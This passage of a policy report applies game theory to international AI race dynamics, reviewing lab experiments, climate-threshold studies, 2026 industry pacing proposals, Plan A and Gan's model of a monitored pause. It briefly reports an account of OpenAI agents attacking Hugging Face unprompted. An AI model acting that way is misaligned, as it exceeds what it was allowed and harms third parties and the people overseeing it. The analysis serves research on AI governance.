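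Real governments are unlikely to work through many rounds of this reasoning. Morris and Shin reply that they don't have to, since a state can reach the same answer by assuming that its rival is equally likely to adopt or restrain. A state with good reason to be more confident that its rival will restrain, perhaps because it has inspected the rival's data centres or dealt with it for years, could hold back at premiums above the cutoff. Laboratory subjects don't reliably choose the risk-dominant option either.

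## Experiments on restraint when defection pays

The thresholds worked out so far assume that players calculate. If people do, their behaviour should change sharply when a change in payoffs turns one type of game into another. In one set of laboratory experiments, cooperation collapsed almost exactly at the predicted threshold, but in another, people behaved much the same across a large change in risk.

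### A race in which unsafe work pays in every round

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

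Unsafe choices carried a delayed risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

Each round also paid something at once:

- 2.4 points to a player who was unsafe against a safe rival
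- 2 points each if both were unsafe
- 1 point each if both were safe
- 0.6 points to a player who was safe against an unsafe rival

Subtracting 1 from each payoff puts mutual restraint at 0, as in the reference game. With no immediate risk, b is then 1.4 and k is 0.4. Since b exceeds k, a single round is a deadlock.

The delayed risk changes the game over the whole race. The next table gives the expected totals for players who keep one pace throughout. The author added the 30 per cent row, which nobody tested.

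| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

The race is a deadlock until the maximum risk reaches about 13 per cent. Being unsafe alone still pays until the maximum reaches 51.5 per cent, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma between those values. It is then an assurance game up to about 92 per cent, above which restraint dominates.

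Given these payoffs, players should show far more restraint at 90 per cent than at 60. By the earlier formula for assurance games, a player at 60 per cent should choose safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will too. At 90 per cent, being 3 per cent sure is enough. Yet in both treatments players chose unsafe in about 56 per cent of rounds after the first. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference before they collected the data.

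They then added the 10 per cent treatment, where the figure was 64 per cent. Players may respond to a large enough fall in risk, but the evidence is weak. The new participants played later than the others, and 69 per cent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between treatments are not statistically significant. Even in the 10 per cent treatment, where players had no self-interested reason for restraint, they chose the safe option more than a third of the time.

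The table leaves out an option the players had. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can be unsafe once and safe afterwards, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum, this carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and gives an expected total of about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments. Small cuts in safety also undermine restraint in Roussel and colleagues' model.

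Restraint does better if players respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four simple strategies. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy the other's last move. At 10 and 60 per cent, both start unsafe and stay unsafe. This richer theory also predicts a large difference between 60 and 90 per cent, so it doesn't explain why the players behaved alike.

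### Copying a rival and falling behind

Players' choices followed their rivals' choices more closely than they followed the risk. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe after both had played safe would have had about a 65 per cent chance if the rival had played unsafe instead. This estimate comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing their main predictions fail. Their planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe overall than others, estimates a rise from 50 to only about 57 per cent, which is not quite statistically significant. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

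The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the player's first-round choice is left out of the analysis. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. In a simpler analysis, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices.

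Part of the difficulty is that a player's position depends on earlier choices. Players usually get ahead by being unsafe more often, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start. An experiment could avoid this by giving some players a random head start. That would also better test what a country does when it falls behind through no choice of its own.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

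In this race, a setback harms only the player who suffers it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone, including an actor that had held back. Experiments on climate agreements include a shared loss of this kind.

The economist Scott Barrett supplied the theory behind these experiments. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), he supposes that a catastrophe strikes every country if their combined emissions cuts fall short of a threshold. If everyone knows the threshold and the others have done their part, a country that shirks brings the catastrophe on itself. When the loss is large enough, it prefers to do its part, and the countries face an assurance game. If nobody knows the threshold, shirking raises the chance of catastrophe only a little. A country may then save more by shirking than it expects to lose from the added risk, in which case the countries face a prisoner's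 dilemma. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference, because each country can use the expected loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention the climate. Each student could give up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten cost the student €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and each pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

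Suppose the other nine each give 15 chips. A student who gives nothing saves €6 and forgoes €0.75 in returns from the pool, for a private gain of €5.25. But the group then misses the threshold, and the student loses €15. In the reference game's terms, b is 5.25 and c1 is 15, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

In another treatment, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after the students had chosen, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. To be sure of avoiding catastrophe, each student now had to give all 20 chips. A student who gives nothing gains €10 and raises the chance of catastrophe by only 20 percentage points, an expected loss of €3. Defection therefore pays (b = 10, c1 = 3), even though all ten students would be better off if everyone gave 20 chips than if nobody gave any.

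In two further treatments, a spin of the wheel set the size of the loss, between €10 and €20, and the threshold was either known or uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then added three narrower threshold ranges, with 300 more students. Each row of the next table covers ten groups.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss for each student | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Average chips given by a group | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
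|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 | 155.5 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 | 77.2 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 | 79.9 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold greatly reduced groups' chances of avoiding the loss. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, six groups gave too little to be certain of reaching it, though they still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group had any chance, as even the most generous gave only 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold. The students facing uncertain thresholds proposed higher targets than the others but then gave far less.

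Even when groups knew the threshold, a single defector could make them fail. In both groups that failed with the threshold set at exactly 150 chips, one student gave much less than promised. Several AI companies trying to hold back together would have the same weakness.

### How much uncertainty restraint can survive

The theory predicts where cooperation should fail. Leaving out one expensive chip saves a student €0.95, after subtracting the lost return. If the possible thresholds span r chips, it also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/r, at an expected cost of €15/r. The gain is larger once r exceeds:

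15 / 0.95 = 15.8 chips

The 145 to 155 range is 10 chips wide and the 140 to 160 range is 20 chips wide, so the line falls between these two widths, and cooperation collapsed there.

When the group is near the line, students are tempted to cheat a little. In the 140 to 160 treatment, suppose nine students each give the 16 chips that would guarantee safety if all ten did so. The tenth would gain €6.20 by giving nothing, but lose an expected €12. Giving only the ten cheap chips would gain €5.70 and lose an expected €4.50, so it pays. If everyone reasons this way, the group gives 100 chips and catastrophe is certain. A rule against AI development that deters only flagrant breaches could fail in the same way.

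Barrett and Dannenberg did not vary the gain from cheating, but its effect can be calculated from their formula. If an expensive chip cost €2 instead of €1, a player would gain €1.95 by leaving one out, and the dividing line would fall from 15.8 chips to 7.7. Cooperation should then fail even in the 145 to 155 treatment. Applied to AI, this means that the larger the growth premium, the more precisely rivals must know where the danger begins for restraint to hold.

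That is a serious problem for restraint on AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace each other along a safety threshold partly because both know where it is. Research that narrowed the range of possible thresholds would help only if the remaining range were small enough. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions from 77 to 117, but no group avoided catastrophe.

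The comparison with AI is limited because, in these games, everyone is safe above the threshold and certain to suffer below it. If the danger from AI instead rises smoothly with capability, rivals would have no clear line to coordinate on, even with perfect knowledge of the danger.

Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face a threshold whose location is uncertain than when there is no threshold. Governments could also create a penalty that is certain where nature does not provide one. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If a country would lose more from these restrictions than it would gain by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to join.

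Talking seems to help too, at least when the threshold is known. Barrett describes an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which six players each had €40 and had to raise €120 between them over ten rounds. If they failed, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever money was left. Half of the ten groups failed, and Barrett thinks the main reason was that players could not communicate. In the Magdeburg experiments, where students could announce their intentions, 18 of the 20 groups with a known threshold succeeded. The two games differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. When the threshold was uncertain, students also made announcements, but mainly to encourage others to give.

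### Changing the temptation itself

A more direct test of the growth premium is to raise the gain from defecting and measure how many people still cooperate. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this with eight prisoner's dilemmas in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. Mutual cooperation always paid 500. The payoff from defecting alone, T, was 600 or 800, and the payoff from mutual defection, P, was 200 or 400. The payoff from cooperating alone, S, varied between 20 and 180.

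In the experiments, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, played all eight games without learning the results in between. Another 1,609 workers on the platform each played only one game.

The next table gives the share of people who cooperated before and after each change. The first two rows are the author's averages over four games each.

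| Change in payoffs | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| T rises from 600 to 800 | 41% to 33% | 54% to 44% | 56% to 55% |
| P rises from 200 to 400 | 42% to 32% | 52% to 46% | 59% to 52% |
| Both rise | 45% to 28% | 60% to 42% | 64% to 53% |

The bottom row is the closest match to a larger growth premium. In the reference game, raising b increases T and P by the same amount and does not change the other two payoffs. Two of the eight games differ in almost the same way, with T and P both 200 higher in one than in the other and S only 20 higher. In the game with the higher payoffs, the gain from defecting against a cooperator is 300 instead of 100, and cooperation is 11 to 18 percentage points lower. Gächter and colleagues did not separately test the difference between these two games. With about 200 people in each game, the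 true difference among those who played only once, measured at 11 points, could plausibly be from 1 to 21 points.

People who played only one game responded to the payoff for mutual defection (P) but not to the temptation payoff (T). This may be because a temptation of 300 looks large only to someone who has also seen one of 100. A government watching the premium grow is perhaps more like the participants who saw all eight games. In all three samples, cooperation was higher when mutual defection paid much less than mutual cooperation. A growth premium that both sides can enjoy even when both defect narrows that difference.

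Cooperation also responded gradually to changes in the payoffs. Between 28 and 64 per cent of people cooperated across the eight games, although someone who cares only about money would defect in all of them. People who expected the other player to cooperate were much more likely to do so themselves. Many people therefore treat a prisoner's dilemma partly as an assurance game. Because all eight games are prisoner's dilemmas, the experiment can't show what happens when a rising temptation to defect first turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

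It is unclear how far this applies to governments. The online workers who played all eight games cooperated in 3.9 of them on average and the students in 3.0, so the level of cooperation depends on who is playing. The stakes were also only a few pounds, dollars or euros. This may explain why players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices in either the AI race or the 2012 Magdeburg experiment, although risk aversion matters a great deal in Jones's model. A government facing a chance of ruin might weigh the risk more carefully than a student with €15 at stake.

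Researchers disagree about which payoff an agreement should change. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combines 96 studies of prisoner's dilemmas with more than 3,500 participants. In games played once, cooperation depended most on how much a player stood to lose by cooperating alone. The temptation to defect mattered most when the same players repeated the game a known number of times. Mengel concludes that making cooperation less risky is a more promising policy than reducing temptation.

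Gächter and colleagues challenge Mengel's result for games played once. They reanalysed the data using only the 36 games that were strict prisoner's dilemmas and in which mutual cooperation gave the highest combined payoff. Neither risk nor temptation then had a significant effect, and in their own experiments the risk of cooperating alone made no clear difference either. For AI, Mengel's findings favour a promise that any country that is cheated will get access to the cheater's technology. Gächter and colleagues' findings favour making mutual restraint more rewarding than a race, for example by sharing the benefits of safer AI among countries that hold back.

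## A monitored pause and the pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, some people who build advanced AI began to call for restraint, usually on condition that their rivals join in. Such an offer is consistent with an assurance game, but an actor can make it without giving anything up, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model even a state that intends to defect wants its rival to hold back. The sacrifices an actor makes, and the conditions under which it would stop making them, are better evidence of which game it is in.

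### Offers to slow down

In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks for government support for an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Fortune (2026) describes the need to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Such tools are useful to those who prefer mutual restraint to a race but won't hold back alone, so the letter fits either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI at some point in the future, which commits the company to nothing now (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

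Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has started to speed up its own development and that safety work needs time to catch up. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
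- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two need partners. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026).

Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's offer came from the company currently winning the race. A leader has an extra reason to propose that everyone slow down, because an equal slowdown preserves its lead.

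Letting evaluators in is riskier, because AI companies have trade secrets to protect. Six researchers from METR have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised. If the access is real, it could help sustain restraint as well as signal good intentions, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts longer when firms cannot hide new systems from each other.

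### Pauses for private reasons

At the end of November, Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Reuters' observation that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint Anthropic says it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

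Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the delay is meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will reportedly extend it if it is unhappy with its own progress by January, a condition that does not depend on its rivals' behaviour.

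A company that slows down to keep thieves out, or to stop its own agents from misbehaving, reduces a private risk. In the reference game, that risk lowers b, the private gain from going ahead. If b is low enough, the company will hold back whatever its rivals do, but only until it has fixed the problem. The same applies to OpenAI if it slowed down because of its own accidents. Amodei describes one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked.

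Both companies have taken steps to slow development but have continued to release frontier models, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its delay. That may mean investors expected a short delay to cost little, though the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and were volatile. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which could mean that it prefers to race or only that it expects others to.

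### Refusals, and a question about the full pause

Neither government has accepted Amodei's idea. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, President Trump refused to slow down, and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". These refusals are consistent with either deadlock or an assurance game between two governments that distrust each other.

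China has a further reason to refuse, because the restraint on offer would keep it behind. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not change what either side would gain by racing.

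In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be safe. thezvi wants him to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. His answer would show which of two games he is in. If he rejects a pause only because he fears authoritarian states, he prefers a mutual pause to a race, and verification could help. If the benefits alone are enough for him to reject a pause, he is in deadlock over a pause, though he might still prefer a mutual slowdown to a race at full speed.

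Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A national law could settle the game among American companies by punishing any that defect, but the game between the United States and China would remain.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for that second game is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China use the plan to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

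The two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Development continues under joint rules until AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, when both sides pause for five years. Each declares how much computing power it has, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Companies can train frontier models only in audited facilities and must make their research transparent. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without worrying that the other will race ahead.

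Plan A also tries to lower T, the payoff from racing alone. Each side keeps its newest computers where the other could reach them if the agreement broke down, so a defector would risk losing the advantage it hoped to gain.

The plan requires less economic sacrifice than its name for the pause suggests. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. A reader's comment under the announcement quotes a footnote in which world GDP grows about 200-fold (apparently misprinted as "200x orders of magnitude") during the 2030s, despite the limits on AI. This would require growth of about 70 per cent a year, far above most of the estimates of unrestrained growth that economists have published. The remaining premium from racing might then have little value. In Jones's model with γ = 2, a person whose consumption had already risen 200-fold would accept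 less than a 0.1 per cent risk of death in return for infinite consumption. But a government that wants supremacy would still be tempted to race.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the same two countries. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe applications. Countries would keep the growth that existing AI can bring and give up only what more capable systems would add, so the growth premium they forgo would be smaller than the premium from AI as a whole.

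### Gan's test of a monitored pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries would keep to an agreement like Plan A. One leads in AI, the other follows, and each can pause or race. Racing may bring strategic control, worth Z to a country that has all of it. Survival without control is worth Y. The countries share control equally if they make the same choice, and a lone racer takes all of it. A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z. Its probability is p0 if neither country races, p1 if one does and p2 if both do. Racing costs c and pausing costs d. The payoffs are:

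- R (both pause) = (1 − p0) × (Y + Z/2) − d
- T (race alone) = (1 − p1) × (Y + Z) − c
- P (both race) = (1 − p2) × (Y + Z/2) − c
- S (pause alone) = (1 − p1) × Y − d

In Gan's example, Y is 1 and Z is 4. The three probabilities of catastrophe are 10, 20 and 40 per cent, racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint then pays 2.5, secret defection 3.2, mutual racing 1.0 and being left behind 0.6, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" Y and Z, so a different choice of Z is just as defensible. With the other values unchanged, the payoffs become:

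- R = 0.7 + 0.45 × Z
- T = 0.8 × Z
- P = 0.3 × Z − 0.2
- S = 0.6

Racing while the rival holds back beats mutual restraint when Z is above 2. If the rival races, racing is better than holding back when Z is above about 2.67.

| Strategic stake Z | Game | Example | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Restraint dominates | Z = 1 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 to 2.67 | Chicken | Z = 2.4 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
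| Above 2.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Z = 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

No value of Z produces an assurance game, because the second racer adds more risk than the first (20 percentage points against 10). The reference game has chicken in its middle range for the same reason. If a lone racer created a 30 per cent risk instead of 20, the second would add less than the first, and values of Z between about 2.3 and 3.2 would produce an assurance game. At Z = 4, an assurance game would require the lone racer's risk to exceed 34 per cent. Whether AI rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how much risk the first and second racers each add, which is as hard to measure as the stakes.

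Deadlock is also impossible, as in RAND's two-country race, because mutual racing only adds danger and expense.

### What monitoring has to achieve

In Gan's model, both countries pay for monitoring before they choose whether to race. If one then races in secret, inspectors detect this at an average rate of m times a month. Detection helps only within the response window, w, the time the victim has before the defector's gain becomes irreversible. The chance that inspectors detect the race in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). If they do, the victim restarts its own programme, and the defector gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

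Defection stops paying when:

m ≥ ln((T − P) / (R − P)) / w

The logarithm is 0.383 in the example. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032, and at that minimum the chance of catching a defector in time is 32 per cent. A defector then expects 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as a country that complies, so it has no incentive to defect. But if a country did defect, it would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that much.

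Each country will spend at most R − P on monitoring, or 1.5 in the example, because it would prefer a race to paying more. One unit of m costs each country 27, so m can be at most 0.056. At that rate, the window must last at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The threat to restart must also be credible. A victim restarts only if P exceeds S. In the chicken range S exceeds P, so the victim would rather stay behind than join a dangerous race, and even perfect monitoring cannot deter a defector.

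Monitoring can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the countries still need some trust. At the minimum rate of 0.032, each would have to be certain that the other would comply. At a rate of 0.045, 52 per cent confidence is enough, but monitoring then uses up 1.2 of the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement. These confidence levels are this report's own calculations from Gan's payoffs.

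### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it makes 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. The response window at the start of the pause is therefore 12 months. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, not on measurements.

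Both countries continue to install chips during the pause. Their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can work faster. After a year of full compliance, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, even though the visible gap in capability would be the same as on the first day.

A shorter window requires more frequent discoveries, which cost more. After 18.9 months, the window is so short that at least one country would not pay for the monitoring it requires. The next table shows how Gan's date changes with the terms of the agreement.

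| Terms | Shortest catch-up time that works, months | Agreement can last until month |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |

In Gan's illustration, matched safety research lowers the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes compliance more attractive, and each country will pay more for inspectors. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. After that, the scheduled restart comes before a defector could catch up.

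Plan A's pause lasts five years. Gan's pause begins much earlier, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so his dates do not apply directly to Plan A. But they suggest that a five-year pause would need cheaper inspections, faster responses or some limit on new chips.

A larger strategic stake can shorten or lengthen the agreement. By the author's calculation from Gan's formulas, the agreement lasts about 30 months at Z = 3, 19 at Z = 4, 11 at Z = 8 and 20 at Z = 20. A larger stake makes defection more tempting, but it also gives each country more to lose in a catastrophe, and so more reason to pay for monitoring. This holds only if monitoring does not become more expensive as the stakes rise.

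The agreement also requires a risk that is neither too high nor too low. Gan's payoffs use milder risks than his simulation, where a race brings an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level, a victim would not dare to restart until 6.1 months of safety research had made the threat to do so credible, and the agreement can last only from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible at once, but restraint is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

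### Close rivals and export controls

The window is shorter when the follower relies less on the leader's ideas. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement could not start at the main example's monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost. Between countries of equal capability, a secret programme puts the defector ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, it can never start.

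Gan also shows why export controls could either help or hurt an agreement. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, and halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's ideas lengthens it to 14.9. Both changes give the leader more time to respond. But if the restrictions also raised the leader's share of control in an open race from half to 55 per cent, the follower would have less to gain from restraint. With no change in catch-up time, the agreement would end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. Gan does not combine the two effects, so the model does not show whether chip controls would make China more or less likely to keep an agreement.

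The calculation assumes that catching up is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would have no reason to cheat, so the temporary lead has to be useful in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack.

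### Slowing down while a rival races

Amodei's proposed waiting period resembles another rule in Gan's paper, which bars researchers from using AI models until they are a certain number of months old. For the leader alone, Gan's rule lowers the chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent. If the follower keeps racing, the rule raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 87 per cent. It slows the leader most in the late, dangerous stage, when the follower can catch up. Gan does not test Amodei's 60 to 90 days, and the numbers are illustrative, but the result supports Amodei's view that domestic limits have to take foreign rivals into account.

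Other unilateral slowdowns do much better. If the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the global risk falls to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent after a mutual pause of the same length. But the leader has lost its whole lead by the end, while a mutual pause can continue, and after 24 months the risk is 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI can remove the danger from the other's programme. If it cannot, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is still 79 per cent.

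### Adding a growth premium

In Gan's example, racing costs each country 0.6 more than pausing and brings no extra income, so there is no growth premium. Suppose racing also brings extra income g, on the same scale as the other payoffs, whether or not a catastrophe follows. T and P then both rise by g, and the most a country will pay for monitoring falls to 1.5 − g. The next table gives this report's calculations, using Gan's catch-up times.

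| Extra income from racing, g | Shortest window that works, months | Agreement can last until about month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 10.9 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 12.2 | Never |

A monitored agreement becomes impossible when g reaches about 0.24, although the two countries would not be in deadlock until g exceeded 1.5. The growth premium makes a race less bad for both countries, so avoiding one justifies less spending on verification, even as defection becomes more tempting.

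A secret defector may not be able to collect the premium, though, because selling the products of a hidden AI programme could reveal the programme. If countries can collect the premium only in an open race, an agreement with g = 0.2 lasts until about month 11 instead of month 4. The premium still shortens the agreement because it gives both countries less reason to avoid an open race.

Limiting new chips would help a pause agreement last longer. In Gan's main example, if neither country's computing power grew, the window for catching cheating would stay at 12 months and the agreement could last for the whole pause. If computing power doubled every three months, the window would shrink and the agreement would last only until month 10.9. But companies use the same chips to serve customers, so a freeze would also hold back the growth that existing AI could bring.
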